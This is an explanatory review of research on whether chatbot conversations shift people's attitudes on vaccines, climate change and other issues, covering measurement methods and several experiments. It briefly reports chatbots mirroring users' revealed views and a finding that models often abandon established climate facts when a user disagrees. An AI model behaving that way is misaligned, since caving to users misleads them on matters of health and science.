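# Do chatbot answers change attitudes on health and environmental issues, and how do prior attitudes affect the change?

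## What counts as a change of attitude, and how can a study detect one?

People increasingly ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude questions that worry or divide the public, including whether a vaccine is safe, how serious climate change is, and whether microplastics do any harm. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have run many experiments on whether text from such systems changes what people think. Their results depend a good deal on what they measured, what they compared it with, and what the participants thought beforehand.

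A chatbot's answers come from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text. The model generates each new answer from the user's question, the conversation so far and any instructions from a company or researcher. People who read the same vaccine leaflet all see the same words, but two people who ask a chatbot about the vaccine may get different facts in a different order. They can also reply to the chatbot.

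What a study shows depends partly on the chatbot's instructions. In a persuasion dialogue, researchers instruct the chatbot to change the participant's view. In information seeking, the user asks questions and the chatbot has no such instruction. Everyday use mostly resembles information seeking, but most of the strong evidence comes from persuasion dialogues.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults use chatbots for health information range from about a fifth to about a third, largely because pollsters word the question differently. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey, found that 20% ever use a chatbot for medical advice. In June, Pew listed eight specific reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms or understanding lab results, and its *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI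 Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of them. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked about frequency and found that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cites OpenAI's own count of more than 40 million people worldwide asking ChatGPT health questions each day. In an October 2025 Pew survey cited by PBS, about 85% of US adults got health information from care providers at least sometimes, compared with about 20% from chatbots.

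News is a smaller use of chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main news source. Press Gazette, a trade publication, notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US. For science, University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) found that television was still the top source and that AI tools were popular mainly among young people. Almost half of the respondents did not regard, or tended not to regard, AI as a reliable source on scientific subjects.

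British respondents were more trusting in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), where 69.8% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on climate change and 66.9% for information on health. They trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television. These figures probably overstate trust among the British public, because regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust and 92.7% of the online panel had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

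### Attitude, belief, confidence, intention and behaviour

A parent whose one-year-old is due for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might talk to a chatbot about it. The question "Did the conversation change anything?" could then mean any of five things.

| What might change | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Issue-specific attitude: the parent's evaluation of the vaccine | "How safe is the MMR vaccine, from 0 to 100?" |
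| Factual belief: what the parent accepts as true | "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" |
| Confidence: how sure the parent is | "How certain are you of that answer?" |
| Intention: what the parent plans to do | "Will you have your child vaccinated?" |
| Behaviour: what the parent does | The child's vaccination record |

A person's beliefs, attitudes and behavior may not match. A parent may accept that a vaccine does not cause autism, still feel uneasy about it, and keep the vaccination appointment anyway because the nursery requires it.

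Studies can easily overlook changes in confidence, which may account for much of the change in attitudes to vaccines. A second report from KFF's May 2026 poll (KFF, 2026) covers adults' responses to four false claims about vaccines, including that researchers have proved a link between MMR and autism. For each claim, at least half of the respondents chose "probably true" or "probably false" rather than "definitely true" or "definitely false". If a parent moves from "probably false" to "definitely false" after a chat, only their confidence has changed, and a yes-or-no question would miss it.

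Belief and behaviour are only loosely related, so a shift in belief does not reliably predict a change in vaccination. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended childhood vaccines, 57% told KFF that the autism claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up with the schedule. Many parents therefore lean towards believing the myth but vaccinate their children anyway.

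The kind of belief also matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on LLM-written text meant to persuade, describes Karakaş and Jaeger's study of meat eating. Conversations with an LLM weakened the beliefs that eating meat is necessary and natural, but did not change the beliefs that it is nice and normal. Arguments can apparently weaken a justification for a behaviour without changing how much people like it.

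A favourable opinion of a chatbot's answer is not a change of attitude on the issue, so it does not belong in the table. Pew found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful, but they could think so without changing their attitudes. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies, which may suggest that a message persuades but do not establish that anyone changed their mind.

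### What each design can establish

The cheapest design is a survey of people who have already used a chatbot. In KFF's poll, 35% of adults who turn to AI for health advice at least weekly lean towards believing that the MMR vaccine causes autism, against 20% of those who never do. Chatbots may have misled people, or people who distrust doctors may be both more open to the claim and more likely to ask a chatbot. KFF also found more belief in vaccine myths among adults without a health care provider they trust. The association between AI use and the belief about MMR remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship, but a single poll doesn't record what these people thought about vaccines before they started using chatbots, so cause could run in either direction.

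Researchers can instead score the same people before and after a conversation. If parents rate the vaccine's safety at 60 on average beforehand and at 66 afterwards, something other than the chat may have caused the rise. Some participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Others think harder about a question the second time they see it. If a study recruits only sceptics, part of the rise may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first scores to score nearer the average on a second measurement even if nothing has affected them.

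Random assignment deals with most of this. A computer gives each parent an equal chance of having a conversation about MMR or receiving no message. With enough parents, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and any change caused by time or repeated questioning should occur in both. The difference between their later scores then estimates the effect of the conversation. Parents may still guess the study's purpose, which remains a problem because only one group has just spent ten minutes discussing vaccines.

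Comparing a chatbot with no message cannot show whether the chatbot did anything a leaflet could not. For that, researchers need an active control, a group that receives another source on the same issue. An experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, described by Noels and colleagues, shows how much the choice of comparison matters, although it tested propaganda articles rather than conversations. Among people who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early LLM, and about 47% of those who read human-written propaganda. The LLM's text therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points over no message but did slightly worse than the human-written text. Without the group that read nothing, the small gap between the two articles could have meant that both worked or that neither did.

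Almost every study in the survey by Noels and colleagues measured the outcome immediately after exposure, although a few teams followed up after a month or more and found that part of the change remained. Some researchers use LLMs to simulate participants instead of studying people. This method failed a direct test on environmental behaviour. Doudkin and colleagues, cited in the same survey, found that simulated users predicted a significant gain from personalised chatbots, but real participants showed no significant change compared with a non-personalised version.

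### Points and standard deviations

Studies report the size of a change in two main ways. Suppose a study randomly assigns parents to talk to a chatbot or to receive no message. Afterward, the chatbot group rates the safety of the MMR vaccine at 65 on average on a 0–100 scale, and the other group rates it at 60. The effect is 5 points.

Whether 5 points is a lot depends on how widely parents differ in the first place. The standard deviation measures that spread, and Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by it:

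d = (65 − 60) / 25 = 0.2

if the standard deviation is 25. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. If parents were much more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would give a d of 0.5. In more tangible terms, and assuming bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen parent from the chatbot group rates the vaccine higher than a randomly chosen parent from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. At 0.5 the figure is about 64%.

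Some before-and-after studies calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the standard deviation of their scores. This usually makes d larger, because people's two answers tend to be closely related and their changes therefore vary less than their scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, a 5-point change gives a d of about 0.45 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes, but 0.2 when divided by that of the scores. The average can also hide how the change is distributed. It is 5 points if all parents move by 5, but also if one in ten moves by 50 and the rest don't move.

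In one of the largest experiments so far, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and attitudes moved by around 10 points out of 100 relative to a control group. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares this to a person who is mildly opposed to beer and, after talking to a barman, becomes lukewarm about it but still prefers wine.

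### What a prior attitude can do

A prior attitude, the one a person held before the conversation, can enter the picture in three ways that are easy to run together.

A person's prior attitude predicts their later attitude. Most parents who distrust a vaccine on Monday will still distrust it on Tuesday, whether or not they talk to a chatbot. The same is true of nearly any opinion, so this correlation doesn't show whether the conversation had an effect.

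It can also moderate the effect, meaning that the conversation moves people by different amounts, or in different directions, according to where they began. Suppose that without a chat everyone stays put. With a chat, parents who started at 30 end at 40, and parents who started at 80 end at 82. The effect is 10 points for the sceptical parents and 2 for the favourable ones, even though the favourable parents still score far higher at the end. Researchers usually test for this with an equation of the form

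later score = a + b × prior + c × chat + m × (chat × prior)

where "chat" is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for the rest. The term b captures prediction, and m captures moderation. In the example b is 1, c is 14.8 and m is −0.16, so the effect of the chat shrinks by 1.6 points for every 10 points of initial approval. Many studies leave out the last term and include the prior score only as a covariate, a variable held constant in the analysis. That sharpens the estimate of the average effect, but it is no test of whether sceptics and supporters respond differently. Even a clear m needs care. A parent who starts at 95 has only 5 points left to gain, so a weaker effect among enthusiasts may reflect nothing more than the end of the scale.

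Finally, people's prior attitudes affect the conversations they have with a chatbot. A worried parent may type "What are the hidden dangers of the MMR vaccine?" and a relaxed one "When should my daughter have her MMR?", and they will read different facts. The chatbot may add to the difference by mirroring, which means changing its position to match the views a user has revealed. Randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot doesn't control what they ask it. If sceptics then change their attitudes less than supporters do, they may have resisted the same information, or they may never have received it. To find out which, researchers need to examine the transcripts or give everyone the same answer.

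Outside the laboratory, prior views may also affect who asks a chatbot. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news weekly, compared with 10% overall, partly because people at the extremes follow the news more closely.

### Favourable and accurate are different scales

Researchers can check opinions on vaccines and climate change against a strong scientific consensus. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and human activity is warming the planet. A parent whose rating of the vaccine's safety rises from 30 to 60 has very probably moved towards the evidence. But an attitude can become more favourable and less accurate, for example if a parent becomes convinced that the vaccine has no side effects at all.

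The evidence on microplastics and artificial sweeteners is less settled, particularly on how much harm ordinary exposure does over many years. If a chatbot makes someone less worried about sweeteners, there is no agreed answer against which to judge whether that is an improvement. Confidence may be a more useful measure, because someone who was certain in either direction and becomes less certain has probably moved closer to what the evidence supports. A scale from "harmful" to "harmless" would not show this change.

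Public infrastructure projects, such as railway lines and wind farms, raise factual questions about cost, noise and emissions, which a chatbot can answer correctly or incorrectly. But two residents who agree on the facts about a wind farm may still disagree about whether to build it, because one cares more about the view and the other about the electricity. There is therefore no correct level of support. A 10-point rise in approval could come from better information or from an answer that gave more space to the benefits than to the costs, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

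## What happens to attitudes when people simply ask a chatbot for information?

When people ask their own questions of a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them, their attitudes seem to change a little or not at all. The evidence is limited because few studies have examined such conversations on health or environmental issues, and some of those had no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused the change.

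### Attitudes before and after a conversation

In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) recruited a nationally representative sample of 937 US adults in November 2024. They randomly assigned each person one of six topics: COVID-19 boosters, climate change, immigration, artificial sweeteners, microplastics or highway reconstruction. The researchers described neighbours discussing the topic and asked participants to gather information from ChatGPT so they could join in. Each participant had to complete at least five turns with GPT-4o, one of the models then available in ChatGPT, and submit a link to the conversation. After excluding broken links and off-topic conversations, the researchers had 747 conversations to analyse.

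Most participants typed plain questions, much as people do at home. Only 179 did anything more elaborate, such as asking for sources or a shorter answer. That is 24% of those with a usable conversation. Xue and colleagues report it as 19% of users, but 19% is the share of all 937 participants. However, participants were preparing to talk to their neighbours, which differs somewhat from asking out of curiosity. Some asked how to persuade the neighbours to get the booster, which invites a one-sided answer even though the researchers hadn't instructed the chatbot to give one.

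Participants rated their attitude to the issue on a scale from 1 to 4 before the conversation and from 1 to 5 afterwards. The last two columns below show both averages converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Issue, and what a high score means | Before (1–4) | After (1–5) | Before (0–100) | After (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines: effective, safe | 2.98 | 3.91 | 66 | 73 |
| Climate change: severe | 3.36 | 4.07 | 79 | 77 |
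| Immigration: beneficial | 2.78 | 3.59 | 59 | 65 |
| Artificial sweeteners: safe | 2.24 | 2.70 | 41 | 43 |
| Microplastics: severe | 3.35 | 4.04 | 78 | 76 |
| Highway reconstruction: beneficial | 3.44 | 3.89 | 81 | 72 |

Every average rose in the original units, but the second scale had a higher maximum. On a common scale, three averages rose and three fell.

Even the converted figures do not measure change, because the questions also differed. Before the conversation, participants in the COVID-19 group rated how effective they thought the vaccines were. Afterwards, they responded to four statements, including that the vaccines are safe and that they contain dangerous ingredients. Someone who considers the vaccines harmless but not very effective could score higher the second time without changing their mind. The apparent 9-point fall for highways may have a similar cause. Participants first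 rated how beneficial reconstruction is for American society, and later responded to statements about congestion, economic growth, pollution and road safety. A person can think both that rebuilding a highway is worthwhile and that it causes pollution. Answers to those four statements were also less consistent with one another than the answers on any other issue, so their average is a rougher measure.

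Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not measure attitude change directly". Asking the same questions before and after the conversation would have helped, but they would also have needed a group that answered them without talking to ChatGPT.

In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 149 undergraduates to use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. The students rated their misconceptions and attitudes on 7-point scales before and after using it. They were taking communication courses at a large university in the American Midwest and took part for extra credit. Those who paid for ChatGPT used GPT-4, and the others used GPT-3.5.

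| Measure (7-point scale) | Before | After | Reported d | d from the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions about flu vaccination | 2.93 | 2.43 | −0.56 | −0.42 |
| Positive attitude to flu vaccination | 5.84 | 6.18 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Misconceptions about climate change | 2.20 | 2.20 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Support for climate action | 5.58 | 5.81 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The reported values of d are larger than those in the last column, apparently because Lu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the students' changes, not of their scores. Attitudes to flu vaccination improved by the equivalent of about 6 points on a 0–100 scale, and support for climate action rose by about 4.

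Oddly, support for climate action rose while misconceptions about climate change did not change. ChatGPT gave explanations in every conversation, and mentioned agreement among experts in 92% of those on climate change, compared with 44% of those on flu. Perhaps the students' belief in climate myths had little room to fall, since their average was already close to the bottom of the scale. They may instead have gained a stronger sense of why the problem matters. But they had also just evaluated climate myths in a study for course credit, and could probably guess which answers the researchers wanted.

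Without an untreated group, there is no way to choose between these explanations. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation, because Lu and colleagues did not pick students for their extreme views. They report only one comparison between groups. Students first read information presenting ChatGPT as either highly credible or not very credible, and which version they read made no difference to the results. Of the 217 students who opened the study, 68 did not finish it and are not included in the averages. The students were also already very favourable to flu vaccination, so we can learn little from the results about people who distrust vaccines.

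### What comparison groups add

A much larger experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), did include a control group. The researchers randomly assigned three quarters of 4,088 US adults to discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to talk to a chatbot about travel. The proposals covered 12 topics, two of them on climate and energy, and included dramatically accelerating the use of wind power on land in the US. The researchers encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, which is a little different from asking it for facts, but they did not instruct the chatbots to change anyone's mind.

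People who discussed the proposals changed their views more than those who talked about travel. On US political issues, including the climate and energy proposals, participants' answers before and after the discussion differed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. This figure overstates the chatbots' effect because it counts movement in either direction, and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, even without a discussion in between. It also covers taxes, benefits and voting rules, so it is not an estimate for climate attitudes alone. The shifts were smaller than those in earlier research where the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

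Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the content of the discussion mattered. The same proposals had come up in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Proposals that gained support in those polls tended to gain support after chatbot discussions too. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern, so merely thinking about a proposal twice doesn't seem to explain the changes in support. Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbot discussions did not bring people's opinions closer together.

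So information from a chatbot can probably shift opinions on policy, at least straight after the conversation. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot does more than a search engine or no help at all, on the narrower subject of which personal actions most reduce greenhouse gas emissions. People who worry about climate change often overestimate the benefit of low-impact actions and underestimate that of high-impact ones.

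They screened 2,725 people and invited only those who fell into the "Alarmed" category, the most worried of the six groups in a standard classification of US climate attitudes. The final sample of 1,201 formed four randomly assigned groups of about 300:

- a personalised chatbot, which had information about the participant's circumstances and a list showing the impact of various climate actions;
- an ordinary chatbot, with no special instructions beyond how to format its answers;
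- a Google search, from which the researchers had removed the AI-generated summaries;
- nothing.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model since surpassed by newer ones. Participants received sample questions, such as whether a year of vegetarianism does more good than skipping a transatlantic flight. They had to reply at least five times and chat for at least three minutes. They did not know a test would follow.

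In that test, participants ranked 14 actions from most to least effective. The researchers calculated how far, on average, each person placed the actions from their positions in a ranking based on published estimates of emissions savings. Participants also rated their intentions on a 5-point scale and their support for climate policies on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Ranking error, in places | Intention to take high-impact actions | Support for climate policies |
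|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, the condition most like everyday information seeking, scored almost the same as people who did nothing. The groups differed by 0.03 places in the ranking and 0.03 points in intentions, a d of about 0.03 in each case. An experiment with about 300 people per group cannot distinguish an effect that small from zero. The published means and standard deviations suggest that the true d could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.19, so a small benefit is possible but a medium one is very unlikely.

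Remshard and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ordinary chatbot increased intentions to take high-impact actions. The tests in their main text do not support this, because they compare the personalised chatbot with each of the other three groups, not the ordinary chatbot with the untreated group. The two chatbots' effects on intentions did not differ significantly (p = 0.077), but that does not show that the ordinary chatbot worked, particularly when its average was so close to the untreated group's.

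The participants were already worried about climate change, which quite possibly explains the weak result for policy support but not for knowledge. The untreated group's policy support averaged 85 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, and none of the comparisons with the personalised chatbot was significant. But when ranking 14 actions by how much they matter, the untreated group was off by an average of 4.26 places, only slightly better than the 4.6 or so expected from a random order. The participants therefore had plenty to learn, and a conversation of several minutes with an ordinary chatbot apparently taught them very little of it.

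One possible reason is that people learn about the things they ask about. A participant who asks whether to buy an electric car may get an excellent answer without learning where heat pumps or recycling belong in a list of 14. If so, the test may have missed useful things participants learned. The personalised chatbot was instructed to raise effective actions that the user hadn't thought of, which could compensate for narrow questions.

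Even the personalised chatbot did only moderately well, though it had been given impact classifications from the same research the team used to score the rankings. It reduced the ranking error by a quarter of a place compared with no treatment (d = 0.23), but its advantage over a web search was not statistically significant. When participants instead rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups did not differ significantly. The personalised chatbot raised intentions more than the web search did (d = 0.22), but it was also instructed to encourage people to take effective and feasible actions, so this part of the experiment partly tests persuasion.

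These findings are a reason for more caution about the students' improvement in Lu and colleagues' study, although the outcomes and the people were different. They do not show whether ordinary chatbots change climate sceptics' attitudes, because nobody in this sample was a sceptic. Conversations designed to reduce scepticism have had some success.

### Does a more complex answer change attitudes more?

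Xue and colleagues had no comparison group, but they could still examine whether attitudes differed with the features of ChatGPT's answers. They looked at seven features, including the number of links and the amount of formatting. Only one, which they call cognitive complexity, had a statistically significant association with later attitudes.

The name suggests an answer with more considerations or a more intricate argument, but the measure is a count of small words. It comes from Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, who analysed more than 50,000 college admissions essays. Software works out what percentage of the words in a text belong to each of eight categories, and combines them as follows:

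index = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

The 30 is there only to keep most scores above zero. The average admissions essay scored about 16. Two sentences can make much the same point about a vaccine and get different scores. "A reduction in the risk of infection is the main benefit of the booster" would get a high score because of its many articles and prepositions. "You probably won't get it if you've had the booster" would get a low one because of its pronouns, auxiliary verbs and negation.

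Pennebaker and colleagues found that essays scoring high on the index tended to contain formal, precise descriptions of objects, events and plans, while low-scoring essays more often contained personal stories. Students with higher scores later got slightly better grades (a correlation of about 0.2). The index was meant to reflect how students think, but for ChatGPT it is probably safest to treat the index as a measure of formal, noun-heavy style.

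Xue and colleagues rescaled the index, so that ChatGPT's answers had an average of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.10. They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each person's later attitude from several variables at once:

later attitude = 1.85 + 0.76 × prior attitude + 0.70 × complexity + other terms

The other terms include the remaining features of the answers, the participant's age, gender, race, education and political affiliation, and the type of issue. At first sight 0.70 looks nearly as large as 0.76, but the two numbers refer to very different steps. The 0.70 is the predicted difference in attitude for a whole unit of complexity, which is ten standard deviations. For a more ordinary difference of one standard deviation, the calculation is

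0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

or 0.07 points on a 5-point scale. That is less than 2 points out of 100. A standard deviation of prior attitude, which is about 0.9 across the six issues, goes with a difference of about 0.7 points, ten times as much.

The 0.07 estimate is also fairly uncertain. The coefficient of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.32, so the 95% confidence interval for one standard deviation of complexity runs from about 0.01 to 0.13 points. This was also one significant result among seven features. If none of the seven were related to attitudes, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

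Even if the association is real, the complexity of the answers may not be what changed people's attitudes. The researchers assigned topics at random, but not the style of the answers. People who wrote more formally tended to get more formal replies, as did people who asked for sources or step-by-step reasoning, and such requests were more common among Democrat-leaning users. The attitude equation controls for education and political affiliation, but not for how participants wrote. However, prior attitude did not predict how complex the answers were.

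The equation also pools six issues on which a high score means different things, such as more concern about microplastics but less concern about sweeteners. Xue and colleagues write that complex answers went with greater perceived risk from microplastics and climate change and with more support for vaccination, sweeteners, immigration and highways. But a single coefficient for all six issues cannot establish this for any one of them, because the association might come from two or three issues and be absent or reversed in the others.

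The equation also does not fully account for differences between the topics. It has one term for controversial issues, one for health and one for policy, so the gap between the controversial and uncontroversial topics has to be the same in health, science and policy. The published averages suggest that the gap varies. After allowing for prior attitudes, later scores are about 0.65 points higher for COVID-19 vaccines than for sweeteners and 0.2 points higher for immigration than for highways, but nearly equal for climate change and microplastics. The equation uses 0.22 for all three. If ChatGPT happened to write more formally on the topics where this estimate is too low, a difference due to the topic would be attributed to complexity. This error could easily be as large as 0.07.

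If everyone had kept exactly the same position between the two ends of the scale, the figure for prior attitude would have been 1.33, because the first scale spans three points and the second spans four. The actual figure of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that 76% of a person's attitude remained after the conversation. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's attitude, because a single survey question measures an attitude imprecisely and the later questions asked about somewhat different things.

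Xue and colleagues included prior attitude as a covariate but did not test it as a moderator. They could have tested whether complex answers were more strongly associated with attitudes among people who started out sceptical. Every participant talked to ChatGPT, so the study could not test whether sceptics respond more or less than others to doing so.

Participants liked complex answers less. When complexity was one standard deviation higher, they rated response quality about 0.12 points lower on a 7-point scale and found ChatGPT less likeable and less intelligent. Xue and colleagues suggest that harder text may annoy readers but make them think more carefully, which could change their attitudes even as they enjoy the conversation less. This is a guess, because they did not measure how carefully anyone thought. It fits with Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-3 (2024), in which people with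 minority opinions reported worse experiences but still shifted their attitudes.

### Who finds the answers credible

A person's existing views may affect how they judge an answer as well as their attitudes afterwards. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then rated the credibility of the claims and of ChatGPT's responses. The ratings depended more on differences between people than on differences between answers. They were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, knew ChatGPT or were younger. Answers with a more positive tone and richer content were also rated more credible.

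Xue and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern across six issues. For each additional point of prior attitude on the 4-point scale, participants rated ChatGPT's credibility about 0.25 points higher on a 7-point scale, with the other variables in the equation held constant. Greater trust in chatbots among people who accept mainstream science can't be the whole explanation, because a high score could mean worry about microplastics or support for rebuilding highways, depending on the issue.

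A correct answer from ChatGPT may do least for people whose beliefs are furthest from the evidence, if those who reject the consensus on climate change find its verdicts less credible. Wang's findings make this plausible but do not establish it, because people can complain about a source and still accept some of what it says, as those with minority opinions in the GPT-3 study seem to have done. Sceptics who argue back may also get a different verdict from everyone else. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a report co-authored by the UN found that the best models answer most questions on climate science correctly but often abandon established facts when a user disagrees.

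## How far do conversations with a chatbot move views on vaccines?

Hesitant parents who spend a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them become more likely to say they will vaccinate their child. In the two largest such trials, the rise was about 7 to 12 points out of 100 compared with parents who received no information about the vaccine. Reading an official leaflet instead produced about as large a rise. Both trials were about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and some other cancers. Both had comparison groups, which Lu and colleagues' study of students and flu vaccination lacked.

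### Scripted chatbots during the pandemic

Some of the vaccine chatbots that researchers tested early in the COVID-19 pandemic had users pick a question from a menu and gave them an answer written in advance. In December 2020, Altay and colleagues randomly assigned 701 French adults to a chatbot with 51 such answers about COVID-19 vaccines or to a 93-word text on how vaccines work. The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, a summary of the trial, reports that 145 of the 338 people in the chatbot group had positive attitudes beforehand and 199 did afterwards. The number in that group who did not want the vaccine fell from 123 to 99. The chatbot group was also more willing to be vaccinated afterwards than the group given the text.

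One to two weeks later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Altay and colleagues suspect the control group caught up, because French media were covering the vaccination campaign heavily at the time. But the chatbot group may equally have moved back toward its earlier views.

Half of the chatbot's users spent between 5 and 12 minutes with it, much longer than it takes to read 93 words. The French trial therefore couldn't show whether the chat format helped or whether people had simply read more. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, kept the amount of reading the same. They recruited 716 adults who had earlier said they were against or neutral about COVID-19 vaccines, and gave each of them four short question-and-answer dialogues adapted from the French material. Half chose their dialogues, and a computer picked at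 random for the rest.

Letting people choose their dialogues, rather than giving them random ones, made no difference to their attitudes and didn't make the dialogues more engaging. Across both groups, the share who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 53% to 44%, with the number of refusers falling from 194 to 167 among those who chose and from 189 to 150 among those who did not. This counts somewhat against the idea that chatbots persuade by answering the questions people have, although every dialogue dealt with a common worry, so even a random one would often have been relevant.

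Brand and Stafford had no untreated group, so they could not establish how much of the fall was due to the reading. They doubt that regression to the mean explains it, because people who were against the vaccines moved less than people who were neutral. The researchers also selected people on an earlier answer, and by the first questionnaire 145 of the 716 already said they would take the vaccine, so much of any regression had probably happened by then. Participants may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

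### Three minutes with a chatbot or an official leaflet

*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM chatbot with the kind of page found on a health agency's website. The participants were parents in the US, the UK and Canada who had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine and did not report that the child had received a dose. Sehgal and colleagues call these parents vaccine-hesitant, but selected them based on the child's vaccination status, not on their views. About half of the parents had been vaccinated against COVID-19 themselves. Still, the parents were mostly unenthusiastic about the HPV vaccine, and on average rated their likelihood of getting the child vaccinated within a year at 28 out of 100.

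After a gap of at least a week, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups:

- no message;
- an official text of 589 to 680 words from their own country's health authorities;
- a "default" chatbot, which used GPT-4o's normal style, with long replies and bullet points;
- a "conversational" chatbot, also GPT-4o, which had to sound informal and keep each reply under three sentences.

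Parents had to spend at least three minutes reading the text or using the chatbot. The researchers instructed both chatbots to persuade the parent to have the child vaccinated, and gave them the parent's main reason for not having done so. The researchers described the AI to parents as "neutral and nonjudgmental".

The 2025 preprint analysed 930 parents, and the final version, published in JAMA Network Open in June 2026, covers 1,297. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports the final version's main results. Immediately after the interventions, these were slightly more favourable to all three than the preprint's results. The table shows how many points higher each group's intention to vaccinate was than that of parents who received no message.

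| Group | Immediately (journal) | Immediately (preprint) | 15 days (preprint) | 45 days (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 13.5 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Default chatbot | about 12 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Conversational chatbot | about 8 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The two approximate figures come from the journal version's effect sizes and the reported gap between groups. The default chatbot and the official text did not differ significantly in either version. The conversational chatbot did about 5 points worse than the text, a significant difference.

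In the journal version, the immediate effects correspond to a d of 0.53 for the text, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. These values look large partly because of how the team calculated d. In the preprint, they divided the effects by the variation left over after accounting for each parent's earlier answer. Dividing the preprint's effects by the ordinary spread of parents' ratings, about 35 points, would give 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20.

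Parents' average ratings were still on the unlikely side of the scale, which ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The preprint's figures imply averages of about 44 after the official text, 40 after the default chatbot and 37 after the conversational one.

### What remained after 45 days

In the preprint, the official text still had a significant effect at 15 days, but neither chatbot did. In the journal version, the conversational chatbot was also still significantly ahead of no message (d = 0.11), unlike the default chatbot. A more durable effect from the conversational chatbot would be odd, since it was the less persuasive of the two, and the preprint's estimates for them are almost the same. Both chatbots probably had a small effect that lasted two weeks, close to the limit of what the trial could detect.

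After 45 days, only the official text still had a significant effect in both the preprint and the journal version. In the journal version that effect was 5.9 points, so it had also fallen by more than half. Even so, the text's effect may not have outlasted the default chatbot's, because the difference between them at 45 days was 3.5 points in the preprint, with a margin of error of nearly 6. The text's effect was significantly larger than the conversational chatbot's, by 5.6 points.

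The conversational chatbot may have done worse because parents learned less from it. In the preprint, it wrote an average of 377 words per conversation, compared with 873 from the default chatbot and around 600 in the official text. But the amount of text can't fully explain the results. The default chatbot's answers were longer than the official text, and parents spent more time on them (about five minutes, compared with four), but they were no more persuasive.

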